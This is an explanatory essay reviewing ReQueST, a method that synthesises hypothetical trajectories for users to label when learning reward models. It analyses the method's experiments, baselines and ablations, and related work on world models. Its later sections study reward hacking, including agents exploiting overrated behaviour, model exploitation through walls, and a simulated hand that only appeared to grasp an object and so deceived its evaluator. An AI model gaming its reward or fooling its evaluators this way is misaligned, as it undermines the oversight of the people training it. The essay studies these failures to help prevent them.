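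A made-up example in the navigation square shows how $\lambda$ works. A ten-step path ends 0.05 short of the goal, and the reward model would predict 1 more reward if the last step ended inside the goal. The agent is already moving at top speed. Suppose the dynamics model centres its prediction of the next position on where the agent's velocity would take it, with a standard deviation of 0.01. To cover the remaining 0.05 in the last step, the agent would have to land five standard deviations from the predicted position, which would lower the log-likelihood by 5²/2 = 12.5.

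With $\lambda = 0.01$, the jump gains 1 and incurs a penalty of 0.125, so the program makes it, and the user sees an agent leap into the goal. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is 12.5 and the program leaves the path alone. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is 1.25, which is still too much, but the program could instead gain an extra 0.01 on each of five steps. Each slip lowers the log-likelihood by only 0.5, so the total penalty for all five is 0.25. The resulting path looks smooth, but no real agent could follow it. A moderate $\lambda$ can therefore produce trajectories that are slightly wrong throughout, which a user is less likely to notice than one big jump.

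The parameter $\lambda$ controls the trade-off between realism and informativeness. A low value lets the program maximise $J$ with little constraint, while a high value keeps it close to behaviour that is possible in the environment. The best value differs between tasks.

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues' project page has videos of Car Racing queries, some tuned for realism and others for informativeness. Among the realistic ones, the query that maximised predicted reward showed a car driving down the road and taking a bend, while the query that minimised it showed the car leaving the road as quickly as possible. The query that maximised disagreement showed the car driving to the edge of the road and slowing down, which makes sense because that is where steps change from good to bad. The query that maximised novelty showed the car staying still. Most of the behaviours in the informative queries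 were similar but less realistic, except that the novelty query showed the car driving towards the white void beyond the edge of the map.

A parked car is novel because most labelled driving presumably involves movement. It is unclear whether either of the novelty queries is worth a user's time. Distance from old data is easy to calculate, but it doesn't account for whether a competent agent would ever reach a novel state.

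### What "lambda = infinity" means

Reddy and colleagues label one setting $\lambda = \infty$. Taken literally, an infinite weight would swamp $J$ and leave the program looking only for the likeliest trajectory. What they mean is a different search. The program chooses the start state and the actions, and the dynamics model fills in every later state:

$$\max_{z_0,\,a_0,\,\dots,\,a_{T-1}} J(\tau), \qquad z_{t+1} = f(z_t, a_t)$$

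where $f$ is the dynamics model's prediction. In the navigation example, neither the jump nor the five slips would be possible, because no choice of velocities within the limit produces them.

Engineers call this *shooting* because it resembles aiming a gun, where one sets the initial conditions and sees where the shot lands. The search with a finite $\lambda$ is close to *collocation*, which optimises states and actions together and requires them to fit the dynamics. Rybkin, Zhu and colleagues (2021) applied collocation to planning with compressed images in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Latent-Space Collocation*. Collocation is attractive partly because it ties each state only to its neighbours. In shooting, a change to the first action affects every later state, so the program has to calculate gradients through the whole chain of predictions, and those gradients can become unstable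 over long trajectories.

The navigation task needed very little of this machinery because its queries lasted a single step. An agent that moves 0.01 per step cannot get from the corner to the trap that quickly. To produce a query about the trap, the program had to start the hypothetical agent beside or inside it, so most of the search was over starting positions.

### The trouble with optimising images

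Comprehensible queries were harder to produce in Car Racing, where Reddy and colleagues had to place extra constraints on the search in addition to the compression and the likelihood term.

Later work on planning suggests why. In *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026) optimised states and actions together in dynamics models learned from video. They found that a very slight change along the gradient to a state far from the goal could make the model predict that the agent would reach the goal in a single step. They compare this to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer.

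If the same thing happens in ReQueST, a higher $\lambda$ won't necessarily help. The likelihood term penalises a trajectory for departing from the dynamics model's predictions, but here the altered state has caused the model to predict the absurd jump, so the penalty can be close to zero. The trajectory then has a high score and a high likelihood, even though the film shown to the user makes no sense. Preventing this requires some restriction from outside the model.

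Psenka and colleagues also prove that there is no neat way around this. If the best trajectories under some objective are exactly those that obey the dynamics model, the objective must depend on how the model's predictions change with the state, which is the very gradient that causes the trouble. Their compromise is to block that gradient in most updates, add noise to the states, and now and then run ordinary shooting to bring the plan back into line. On a task of pushing a block over 40 steps, this reached the goal in 59.0% of trials, compared with 46.6% when they let the gradient through. Shooting by gradient descent managed 51.0%, and their adaptation of collocation only 15.0%. (They measured success inside the learned model, and they were planning towards goals, not writing questions. The numbers make the explanation for Car Racing plausible but don't test it.)

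These results favour shooting over free optimisation of states, but shooting can still produce plans that work only in the learned model. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to find action sequences that would reach a goal according to a learned model, then ran the same actions in a simulator. As the search went on, the plans kept improving according to the model but failed in the simulator, because the search had steered into states where the model's predictions were wrong. The cross-entropy method, which samples many action sequences, keeps the best and samples again around them, showed almost no gap between the model and the simulator.

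A query built with $\lambda = \infty$ therefore follows the dynamics model, which may not match the real world. This does limited harm in a query. If the user sees a car on the grass and labels it "unsafe", the label is correct for that picture, even if the steering in the query would never have taken a real car there. Labelling it wastes some of the user's time, but the reward model learns nothing false from it. The harm is greater if the picture is so garbled that the user has to guess.

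Rahtz and colleagues used a simpler search. They took each starting frame from a real recording and changed only the actions, using gradients passed back through the reward model and the dynamics model. They kept two of the four scores, maximum and minimum predicted reward. For the first round of queries they used random actions, so they needed no labelled demonstrations. Starting from real frames limits the queries to situations that some sequence of actions can reach from a recorded frame. A query could not start with the agent in a trap on the far side of the map, for example, unless someone had recorded a frame there.

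They also replaced the three categories with a continuous rating from −1 to 1, and suspected that this made the search easier. If "good" applies only when the agent eats an apple, small changes to the actions will usually leave the predicted reward unchanged, so the gradient can't guide the search. If the rating rises as the agent gets closer to the apple, the search can follow the gradient towards higher reward. They couldn't check this because the reward models they trained on categories were too poor.

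### Planning with the finished reward model

Once the user is satisfied, the deployed agent chooses its actions by *model predictive control* (MPC). It uses the dynamics model to predict where various sequences of actions would lead, and picks the sequence with the highest total predicted reward. It then carries out only the first action or first few, observes where it has ended up, and plans again.

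Leike and Reddy chose MPC for safety. An agent that learned by trial and error would have to drive into the ditch before it learned to avoid it, whereas an MPC agent can predict the ditch and its reward, then choose another action. It also needs no further training once the two models are ready.

At each planning round, Rahtz and colleagues' agent generated 128 random sequences of 100 actions. Each sequence consisted of some number of turns to the left or right, followed by movement straight ahead. The agent predicted a frame and a reward for every step, giving each reward 0.99 times the weight of the one before, so the hundredth counted about 37% as much as the first. It then carried out the first 50 actions of the best sequence. The researchers sampled sequences instead of following gradients because the hand-written bonus they had added for eating an apple had no gradient.

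Building a query from scratch is slow. An episode of 900 steps requires up to 18 rounds of planning and 230,400 predicted frames. With 50 machines in parallel, the researchers needed about 15 minutes to compute an episode that lasts about 15 seconds at the speed people play the game.

Planning again from the observed state keeps errors in the dynamics model from accumulating. If the car slides further than predicted, the next plan starts from the car's actual position. Replanning doesn't correct errors in the reward model, because the deployed agent never observes a true reward. If the reward model scores a patch of grass as road, it will do so each time the agent replans.

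## Did ReQueST learn better reward models than the alternatives?

Replanning can't repair a bad reward model, so a deployed agent's success is a reasonable test of the reward model it plans with. Reddy and colleagues ran this test in three domains. In all three, ReQueST beat methods that could only query the user about what an agent had actually done, and Reddy and colleagues reported that its final performance was at least twice theirs. However, the design of the test made a large gap almost inevitable in two of the domains, and Car Racing is the fairest of the three comparisons.

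### Three test beds

MNIST is a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Reddy and colleagues included it to test the choice of queries separately from planning. The state is an image, the action is to name the digit, and a query is a synthetic image that the user has to name. An autoencoder that compresses each image to eight numbers generates the queries. The training environment contains only the digits 5 to 9, and the test environment only 0 to 4. High and low predicted rewards are not useful targets when the task is just to name a digit, so the researchers used only the disagreement and novelty scores.

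In navigation, the agent starts in one corner in training and in the opposite corner in the test. Each query is a single step that begins at (0, 0), and the program searches over where the step ends. Reddy and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0, so the dynamics model does not limit the end point, and the hypothetical agent can jump from the corner into the trap, dozens of times further than a real agent could move in one step. The simulated user considers only the end point, so it is effectively labelling a spot in the square as good, neutral or unsafe.

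Car Racing shows the track from above in colour frames of 64 × 64 pixels. Driving onto a new patch of road is good, leaving the road is unsafe, and driving over a patch again is neutral. A single frame does not show where the car has been, so the reward model also receives the memory of the LSTM that predicts the next frame. Reddy and colleagues used the same distribution of starting states in training and testing because they found the task hard enough without a shift.

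| | MNIST | Navigation | Car Racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query | One image | One step | 50 steps |
| Training | Digits 5 to 9 | Start at (0, 0) | Ordinary starts |
| Test | Digits 0 to 4 | Start at (1, 1) | The same |
| What generates the queries | Autoencoder trained on all ten digits | Dynamics written by hand | Dynamics learned from random driving |
| Value of $\lambda$ | 0.1 (disagreement), 0.01 (novelty) | 0 | ∞ |
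| Labels in the main chart | About 1,500 | About 400 | About 25,000 |

The charts count labels on single steps, so 25,000 labels in Car Racing amount to 500 clips.

### Against agents that ask about what they have done

In one baseline, an agent acts in the training environment, planning with the current reward model, and the user labels its behaviour. Reddy and colleagues adapted this from Christiano and colleagues' method, replacing comparisons with labels. In the other baseline, the agent acts at random and the user labels that behaviour. For MNIST, the baseline draws random digits from 5 to 9.

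On MNIST, ReQueST was substantially more accurate than the baselines. In navigation, neither baseline ever reached the goal in the test environment, while ReQueST's success rate fluctuated between about 0.6 and 0.8 in the chart that Leike and Reddy published. In Car Racing, ReQueST's true reward peaked near 1,700, and the baselines stayed under 1,000. ReQueST's performance can't meaningfully be called twice that of the baselines in navigation, where they scored zero, and in Car Racing that ratio holds only if the best baseline finished at around 850 or lower.

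ReQueST's agents also did better than the demonstrations their reward models started from. In navigation, the agent went straight to the goal, while the demonstrator had taken a winding path. In Car Racing, the agent drove faster than the slow, cautious demonstrator and covered more new road. This is good evidence that the agent was following a learned reward and not just copying.

Each curve averages three runs with different random seeds, and the shaded bands show one standard error. With three runs, a 95% confidence interval extends about 4.3 standard errors to either side, if the results are normally distributed, so two curves whose bands barely separate could easily have the same true average. The difference between zero and 0.6 in navigation is too large to be explained by this uncertainty, but some of the smaller differences may not be. More runs would be easy to add, since the researchers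 released their code as *ReQueST* (2019), with notebooks that reproduce the figures.

### No crashes, but no guarantee of arriving

The navigation task also tests whether the reward model can learn about danger without an agent entering it. Reddy and colleagues took a separate set of expert and random trajectories and checked how many of the unsafe states in it each reward model classified as unsafe. With ReQueST, the reward model came to recognise all of them. The deployed agent's *crash rate*, meaning how often it got caught in the trap, fell from about 0.9 to almost zero within 250 labels. The baselines' crash rates stayed between about 0.7 and 0.9. (Reddy and colleagues put the baselines' failure rate at 75%. This presumably refers to the trap, since the baselines failed to reach the goal every time.)

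The maps of predicted reward show why. ReQueST's map has a patch of heavy penalty in the upper right, roughly the shape of the trap. The baseline's map has no such patch, and its reward model wrongly treats the area beyond the goal as part of the goal.

An agent can avoid crashing without ever reaching the goal, for example by staying at (1, 1). If ReQueST's agent succeeded 60% to 80% of the time and almost never crashed, then in 20% to 40% of cases it must have reached neither the goal nor the trap. It had plenty of time, since an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps and a direct crossing takes under 150. Perhaps the planner had little to guide it far from the goal, where the predicted reward is close to zero in every direction, but none of the experiments isolates the cause.

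Rohin Shah, who reviewed the work in the Alignment Newsletter, liked the experiments but did not accept that the method trains an agent without visiting unsafe states. The dynamics model learns from an agent acting at random, which will certainly get into some unsafe states. If safe human demonstrations replaced the random agent, he thought, the model would generate only safe behaviour, so the user would never get to label anything unsafe. He thought it possible but unlikely that the model would generalise correctly to unsafe states.

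The objection about random data is right for Car Racing, and Rahtz and colleagues also describe the exploration behind the original experiments as potentially unsafe. The objection doesn't apply to navigation, where the researchers wrote the dynamics by hand, so no agent had to explore to collect data. But ReQueST is meant for environments whose dynamics are unknown, so writing them by hand avoids half of the problem. A stronger demonstration, which neither domain provides, would have a program learn the dynamics from safe behaviour alone and then generate dangerous cases accurately.

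### How much of the gap was built in?

Reddy and colleagues trained the MNIST autoencoder on all ten digits, so ReQueST could generate the digits 0 to 4 and have the simulated user label them. The baseline drew only from the digits 5 to 9. Because its classifier never trained on examples labelled 0 to 4, it should score close to zero on the test digits however many labels it gets. The researchers disclose in a footnote that they used all ten digits to simplify the experiments. An autoencoder trained only on the digits 5 to 9 might have struggled to produce a recognisable 2.

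The navigation baselines had a similar handicap. An agent that takes 1,000 steps at full speed in random directions typically ends up about 0.01 × √1000 ≈ 0.32 from where it started. The centre of the square is 0.71 from the starting corner, and the trap lies towards the opposite corner. Once the reward-maximising agent has found the goal, it has no reason to go to the trap. Reddy and colleagues call this result unsurprising.

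In an appendix, they evaluated the same methods in the training environment, where there is no distribution shift. ReQueST did about as well as the baselines or worse, on both MNIST and navigation. This makes sense, because if the agent will always start at (0, 0) and go to the goal, a label on a spot in the far corner, off its route, is mostly wasted.

The MNIST and navigation results support the limited claim that a reward model needs labels from the kinds of situations the agent will meet, and that synthesis can supply them when the agent's behaviour in training does not. In the abstract of the conference version, Reddy and colleagues claim an advantage in new environments with different starting states, which is about what these two domains show. The results don't show how big the advantage would be in a task that wasn't designed to require it.

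Car Racing is more informative because the baselines faced no distribution shift and still did worse than ReQueST, which was designed to seek varied clips. Reddy and colleagues attribute this mostly to the baselines' clips, which lacked variety and rarely showed the car off the road, so the resulting reward models could not reliably tell good, neutral and unsafe steps apart.

However, the ReQueST queries in Car Racing started from real frames and followed the learned dynamics, so most of them presumably showed driving that a real agent could have done if it had tried. Neither baseline tries to explore. An agent that set out to drive badly in the actual game, or to find the places where its reward models disagreed, might have collected labels just as useful. Without such a baseline, it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from synthesising behaviour and how much from seeking out a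 wide range of it. On a real road, synthesising bad driving would clearly be safer than making a car leave the road on purpose, but that doesn't show that it produces a better reward model.

### Against random inventions

Another experiment compares ReQueST with a baseline that has the same generator, which the other baselines lacked. This baseline samples at random instead of optimising the four scores. On MNIST it draws random images from the autoencoder, in navigation it picks positions evenly across the square, and in Car Racing it takes random actions inside the dynamics model. ReQueST did significantly better in Car Racing. It had a more modest advantage on MNIST and in navigation, where it learned faster.

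A made-up example shows why random queries do fairly well in navigation. Suppose the trap has a radius of 0.1 and so covers about 3% of the square. The chance that 100 random positions all miss it is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. Random sampling therefore usually finds the trap within 100 queries, but only about three labels fall inside it, too few for the reward model to learn its shape. ReQueST's queries concentrate where the shape is still uncertain. After the first few rounds, the queries that maximise predicted reward cluster inside the goal, those that minimise it cluster inside the trap, and those that maximise disagreement gather around the edges of both. The novelty queries go to the corners of the square, where the user's labels show that neither region extends that far.

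The same figures are a reason for caution about how the researchers measured success here. They scored the navigation reward models by accuracy on positions spread evenly over the square, so with a trap of radius 0.1, a model that missed the trap completely but got everything else right would still score 97%. The crash rate of an agent trained on random positions would have been more informative, but they did not use it for this comparison.

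In navigation, most of the improvement over the original baselines probably came from being able to ask about any position, and optimisation somewhat reduced the number of labels needed. In Car Racing, optimisation made a clear difference. Most random sequences of steering and braking are probably similar, so a program has to search for the ones that would improve the reward model.

### Realistic or informative queries

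Reddy and colleagues varied $\lambda$, the weight on realism, and found a different best setting in each domain.

On MNIST, an intermediate value of $\lambda$ worked best, and somewhat unrealistic digits helped. The choice of value was not critical, since accuracy stayed between roughly 88% and 96% across the sweep. Even with $\lambda = 0$, the images were not arbitrary, because the search varied the autoencoder's eight numbers rather than the pixels.

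In navigation they compared only $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = \infty$, and described this as a sanity check. With $\lambda = \infty$ the single step can end no more than 0.01 from the starting corner, so no query can include the trap, and this setting was bound to fail and do worse than $\lambda = 0$.

In Car Racing, $\lambda = \infty$ did best. To try finite values, the researchers had to restrict the search, because optimising states freely produced incomprehensible clips even when $\lambda$ was high. They fixed the first frame to a real one. For each later frame, the dynamics model predicts five possible next states with a weight for each, and the program could only change the weights, which made the next state a blend of the five. The clips became easier to understand, but staying with the model's own predictions still led to a better agent.

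Reddy and colleagues conclude that realism matters more when training and deployment are alike and strange clips are hard to label, and that informativeness matters more when deployment will be different. This is plausible, but it rests on three domains, and in two of them the researchers created the difference between training and deployment. Someone using ReQueST on a new task may not know how different deployment will be. They also couldn't run the same sweep over $\lambda$, because scoring each setting requires the true reward in the test environment. The main experiments used values of $\lambda$ consistent with those that did best in the sweep, while the baselines had no $\lambda$ to adjust, so the comparison may slightly favour ReQueST.

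### Removing one score at a time

Reddy and colleagues ran an ablation study, leaving out one acquisition function at a time to find out what each contributes.

On MNIST, removing the disagreement score lowered accuracy. The score produced ambiguous but coherent queries, such as a digit halfway between two others, and labelling one helps the classifier locate the boundary between the two digits. The novelty score helped at first, but later in training, leaving it out improved accuracy. The novel images were numerically far from the labelled ones, but they were grainy and kept showing the same few digits.

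In navigation, disagreement was the only score whose removal on its own hurt accuracy. In Car Racing, the score that minimises predicted reward mattered most. Unsafe states are rare unless the program searches for them, and the clips of the car leaving the road gave the reward model the examples it lacked.

Reddy and colleagues suggest that ensemble disagreement is useful where the program can estimate its uncertainty accurately, as it can when a digit is represented by eight numbers or a position by two. Disagreement contributed less with images of a racetrack. Christiano and colleagues and Ibarz and colleagues had already found it disappointing on Atari, so the pattern now extends across several image-based tasks. Choosing queries that show the user the worst thing that could happen improved the reward model more than choosing them by the model's own uncertainty.

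Removing one score at a time can understate what that score contributes, because the remaining scores may produce similar queries. In navigation, the queries that minimise predicted reward land inside the trap and the disagreement queries land around its edge. Without the first kind, the user still labels plenty of points near the trap. Several of the differences between ablated versions are also small, so three seeds may be too few to establish them. Only the MNIST ablation tested each score on its own, because MNIST had just two scores. In navigation and Car Racing, a run with only the disagreement score would have been especially useful, because that score is information gain calculated with four networks.

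### The missing competitors

The baselines included neither volume removal nor the roboticists' version of information gain. This is understandable in Car Racing, since both methods normally need hand-written features. They would have been easy to include in navigation. Once the three reward values are fixed, the true reward there depends on only six numbers, the centre coordinates and radius of each of two circles. A program that kept a probability distribution over those numbers could probably have located both circles with far fewer than 400 labels, although it would have had the circular shape built in, whereas ReQueST's neural networks had to learn it.

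Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues (2022), a separate research group, used a modified ReQueST as one of the baselines in *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning*. Their own method, GEM, has this sort of built-in knowledge. It is given one demonstration of a person arranging simple shapes and has to infer which relationships the person intended. If a triangle ends up between a circle and a square, the person may have wanted it to the left of the circle, close to the square, or both.

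GEM gives each pair of objects its own term in the reward. It then proposes a simpler explanation, for example that the square is irrelevant and only the distance between the triangle and the circle matters. To test this, it synthesises an arrangement in which the square is far away and the triangle has moved round the circle, and asks the user whether this is acceptable. If the user says yes, GEM can rotate the pair to any other angle and add the new arrangements to its training data without asking again.

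Netanyahu and colleagues report that GEM significantly outperformed the baselines, both in how well its rewards generalised to new environments and in how few queries it needed. GEM and ReQueST both synthesise their queries, so the comparison suggests that the form of the reward model matters as well as the choice of question. GEM applies one answer about a rotated triangle to every angle, while a general-purpose network may need many more labels to learn that the angle doesn't matter. However, GEM's assumptions are about how objects sit relative to each other, so it would not help with a task like car racing.

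## Can synthesised queries catch reward hacking before deployment?

Reddy and colleagues claim that ReQueST detects and corrects reward hacking before deployment. For this they rely mainly on $J_+$, one of the four acquisition functions, which synthesises the behaviour with the highest predicted reward.

### Checking the top-rated behaviour

After the user labels a top-rated behaviour neutral or unsafe and the program retrains the reward model, a different behaviour has the highest rating. Repeated rounds should therefore remove false positives in roughly the order an agent would exploit them.

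In the navigation task, a reward model trained only on the demonstrations predicts even higher reward past the goal, further up and to the right. The first $J_+$ queries are therefore in the upper right corner of the square, and an agent deployed at this stage would go there too.

The user labels the corner neutral, and retraining lowers the predicted reward there. Within a few rounds, the $J_+$ queries settle inside the goal, and the user's labels start to match the predictions.

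The queries also help the user decide when to stop. Reddy and colleagues suggest continuing until the best-rated and worst-rated behaviours seem correctly rated, and the queries that maximise disagreement are hard even for the user to judge. They consider this safer than deploying the agent and watching what it does.

How well a query previews deployment depends on the task. In Car Racing the match is close, because the deployed agent plans 50 steps ahead in much the same way as the program builds a 50-step $J_+$ query. In navigation the agent plans 500 steps ahead, but a one-step query can show only that the reward model overrates a corner, not the agent's route there.

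### What the false-positive test measured

Reddy and colleagues measured false positives only in navigation. They took 100 expert and 100 random trajectories, with a balance of good, neutral and unsafe steps, and counted how many neutral and unsafe states each reward model classified as good. With ReQueST, these mistakes became rare. The two baselines did significantly worse.

This shows that the finished reward model no longer had its most obvious false positive, but not that the $J_+$ queries removed it, because ReQueST used all four kinds of query and the baselines could hardly reach the far corner. The navigation reward model was no less accurate when the researchers left out $J_+$ in their ablation.

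The task was probably too easy for $J_+$ to make a difference. If the overrated area covers a quarter of the square, the chance that ten random positions all miss it is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. Almost any queries spread over the whole map will find an error that large. Searching for the highest predicted reward should be most useful when false positives are rare and hard to hit by chance. The published results show no false positives like that in the navigation task after the first few rounds.

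Counting misclassified states can also miss some overrating. If the networks give a neutral state a 45% probability of being "good" and 55% of being "neutral", it presumably counts as correctly classified, but its predicted reward is 0.45 when it should be 0. Slightly overrated neutral states near the start could explain why some of ReQueST's agents reached neither the goal nor the trap in the test, though a weak planner could also explain this.

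### One bad plan in a thousand

The larger problem is that the test set consisted of trajectories from experts and random agents, whereas a planner searches for trajectories with high predicted reward. Errors in predicted reward that are rare in the test set can therefore be common in the plans an agent carries out.

Suppose that one plan in 1,000 is a false positive, with a predicted reward higher than any good plan's. A planner that scores *n* independent plans meets at least one with probability

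$$1 - 0.999^{\,n}$$

In this example, the probability of at least one false positive is 12% for 128 plans, the number that Rahtz and colleagues' agent considered each time it planned. An episode had up to 18 rounds of planning, or 2,304 plans, which raises the probability to 90%. With 10,000 plans it is above 99.99%. These figures treat plans as independent, but all the plans in a round start from the same frame, so false positives would probably come in clusters. The example also assumes that a false positive outscores every good plan, since otherwise the planner would not choose it. But a better planner makes the problem worse, because it searches more plans and finds more of the reward model's mistakes.

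Ruling out an error rate this low would take a large test set. If a reward model makes no mistakes on *n* independent test cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. Neighbouring steps of a trajectory are very similar, so Reddy and colleagues' 200 trajectories are closer to 200 independent cases than to the total number of steps. Even a perfect result on 200 cases would be consistent with an error rate of 1.5%, and at that rate a planner scoring 128 plans would have an 86% chance of at least one false positive. Lowering the limit to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 independent cases without a mistake.

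Synthesising $J_+$ queries avoids much of this effort, because the process searches for the mistakes instead of waiting for them to turn up. If a run of queries reveals no mistakes, how reassuring that is depends on how thorough the search was. A deployed agent that searches more thoroughly than the query synthesiser may find false positives that the user never saw.

### Small average error, large loss

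*Regret* is the difference in true reward between the best available behaviour and what the agent does. In 2024, Fluri and colleagues proved that low training error does not guarantee low regret.

A hypothetical delivery robot illustrates the problem. It can go by road, for a true reward of 1, or across a frozen lake, where it usually falls in, for a true reward of −10. In the training data, 99.9% of trips go by road and 0.1% cross the lake. The reward model correctly predicts 1 for the road but predicts 2 for the lake, which is off by 12. Its average error on the data is 0.001 × 12 = 0.012. Because the predicted reward is higher for the lake, the robot crosses it on every trip, and its regret is 1 − (−10) = 11.

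If only one training trip in 10,000 crosses the lake, the average error falls to 0.0012 and the regret stays at 11. However low the developers set the error limit, some set of training data will meet it and still produce a robot that goes into the lake. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* discusses this problem as *objective mismatch*. Developers train a reward model to predict preferences accurately, but they care about the behaviour it leads to.

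A little algebra shows which errors do the damage. Write $R$ for the true reward, $\hat{R}$ for the predicted reward, $\tau^*$ for the best behaviour and $\hat\tau$ for the one with the highest predicted reward. Since $\hat{R}(\hat\tau) \geq \hat{R}(\tau^*)$,

$$\underbrace{R(\tau^*) - R(\hat\tau)}_{\text{regret}} \ \leq\ \underbrace{R(\tau^*) - \hat{R}(\tau^*)}_{\text{underrating of the best}} + \underbrace{\hat{R}(\hat\tau) - R(\hat\tau)}_{\text{overrating of the chosen}}$$

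For the robot, the first term on the right is 0 and the second is 12. If every possible behaviour makes up at least a fraction $p$ of the training data, the sum can't exceed the average error divided by $p$, which here is 0.012/0.001 = 12. This bound becomes useless in larger tasks. An agent that chooses among three actions 50 times has about 7 × 10²³ possible action sequences, so $p$ is at most about 10⁻²⁴.

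A $J_+$ query checks the second term directly. The program shows the user the lake crossing because it has the highest predicted reward, 2, and one label of "unsafe" corrects the reward model where the robot was about to rely on it. The query doesn't check the first term. If the reward model underrates a safe tunnel, the robot will keep to the road and the top-rated behaviour will look fine. That would be a missed opportunity, though not reward hacking. ReQueST's other queries, particularly those that show the worst-rated behaviour, are better suited to finding the tunnel.

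No amount of checking is likely to make the reward model rank everything correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates and extends a theorem that Skalse and colleagues published in 2022. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Their theorem applies to any environment with finitely many states and actions, and to any set of policies that contains all the small variations on at least one of its members. Under these conditions, two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. The 2026 paper also proves that confining the agent to nearly optimal policies doesn't help.

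The two policies in the theorem may differ negligibly in value, so the theorem doesn't imply that an agent will choose something terrible. But "no reward hacking" is too strict a standard for a learned reward, and developers need to ask how large the reversals are and whether the agent's search will reach them.

### Hacks that the generator can't produce

A query can only show behaviour that the environment model can generate. If the recordings never included an open door, the model probably can't produce a film of an agent going through one, so the user can't label it.

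ReQueST's usual agent partly avoids this problem because it plans with the same dynamics model that was used to write the queries, so it can't deliberately plan a hack that the model can't represent. It could still come across one by accident, for example if the real environment puts it in front of an open door and the reward model gives that unfamiliar image a high score. The problem also remains if developers use the reward model to train an agent by trial and error in the real environment, which Reddy and colleagues mention as an option, because such an agent can discover behaviour that the dynamics model never contained.

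Reddy and colleagues propose retraining the environment model as an agent explores the training environment. This would widen the range of possible queries but lose part of the original advantage, since the agent would have to reach new situations before the program could generate queries about them.

### Hacks that the user can't recognise

A more thorough search doesn't help if the user mistakes a bad behaviour for a good one. Krakovna and colleagues' simulated hand, which only appeared to grasp the object, would pass a $J_+$ query if the film came from the same camera. The user would label it good, and retraining would reinforce the error. Once the reward model has learned to predict the labels of a user who can be fooled, the program may even favour such behaviour, because it searches for whatever scores highest.

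Some tasks are too complicated for a person to judge from a video. Reddy and colleagues give the examples of running a public transport system and choosing a sequence of drug treatments. They suggest combining ReQueST with recursive reward modelling or iterated amplification, two proposals in which trained AI systems help people evaluate work they could not assess alone, but they did not test either combination. Their navigation experiment doesn't test this problem, because the simulated user looks up whether a position is inside the goal and can't be deceived.

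### Shortcuts through walls

Even a perfect reward model is not enough if the plan depends on a mistake in the dynamics model. Suppose the dynamics model wrongly predicts that a robot can pass through a wall, so the highest-scoring plan goes through the wall to the goal. If the program shows this plan as a query, the user may reasonably label the last steps good because the robot is at the goal, but the deployed robot will drive into the wall.

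Errors of this kind are called *model exploitation*, and the theorem about reward functions has a counterpart for them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also contains a formula for how far ahead an agent can safely plan. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability that the dynamics model assigns to the wrong next states, over all states and actions. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest reversal that the developers will tolerate, meaning that the model and reality never disagree about two policies by more than $\varepsilon$ in both directions. The safe planning horizon is

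$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

Rahtz and colleagues' agent gave each step 0.99 times the weight of the one before, which makes its effective horizon 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 steps. On this scale, total reward can't exceed 100. To rule out reversals larger than 10, $\delta$ has to be below about 0.0011. In other words, even the model's worst prediction may misplace only about 0.1% of the probability. (The theorem covers finitely many states, so for video frames this is only a rough guide. It also describes the worst case, and a typical error would do less harm.)

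*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) uses people's judgements to repair the dynamics model itself. In its example, one route through a maze takes seven steps and another takes three because it cuts through a wall. Someone asked which route does the task better may choose the short one, reinforcing the error, whereas someone asked which is more physically realistic will choose the long one.

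Their method uses the same formula for comparisons as Christiano and colleagues, but replaces the total reward of each segment with its log-likelihood under the dynamics model. Training therefore raises the predicted probability of the movement that the user found more realistic. Each query compares two single steps. The program starts queries more often from states where three dynamics models disagree, because their predictions are most likely to be wrong there.

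In the experiments, a program with access to the true dynamics answered the queries. A dynamics model learned from scratch needed about a million labels to match the same kind of model trained on 1,000 real transitions. Repairing an existing model took far fewer labels. On 10 × 10 mazes, 1,600 labels from the targeted method raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% from choosing starting states uniformly. On 20 × 20 mazes, the advantage was smaller (94.9% against 93.2%) and the confidence intervals overlapped. In the puzzle game Sokoban, with 100,000 labels for each method, the targeted method improved the original model, while uniform choice made it worse.

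These results show that judgements of realism can correct a dynamics model, but not that the corrected model is safe to plan with. A 10 × 10 maze has at most 400 combinations of position and move, so 1,600 labels is generous, and a model with 97.2% accuracy could still get about 11 combinations wrong. One wall missing from the model can be enough to give an agent a false shortcut. In a deterministic maze, a single confident mistake raises $\delta$ to 1 and reduces the safe horizon to $1 + \varepsilon$. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction error and uncertainty, but did not report in their main experiments whether a planner still found shortcuts.

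ReQueST and RENEW could use the same queries. The $J_+$ query is already the plan most likely to exploit a missing wall, so the user could rate the behaviour and say whether it could happen. Asking whether it could happen would target the errors that a planner would exploit, which may differ from those on which three dynamics models disagree.

### Repairing a reward that people wrote by hand

The most extensive recent test of the same general idea starts with a handwritten reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the flawed reward and learn a correction $g$ to add to it:

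$$\hat{r}(s,a,s') = \hat{r}_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

In each round, the method trains an agent to maximise the current reward, then runs both the agent and a *reference policy* in a simulator. The reference policy is an existing way of doing the task that may be mediocre, such as an imitation of a few demonstrations. A simulated user compares trajectories from the two, and a neural network learns the correction from the answers. The agent's trajectories play the same role as ReQueST's $J_+$ queries, since they show what the current reward encourages. However, the method has to train and run an agent every round, so it needs a simulator in which bad behaviour does no harm.

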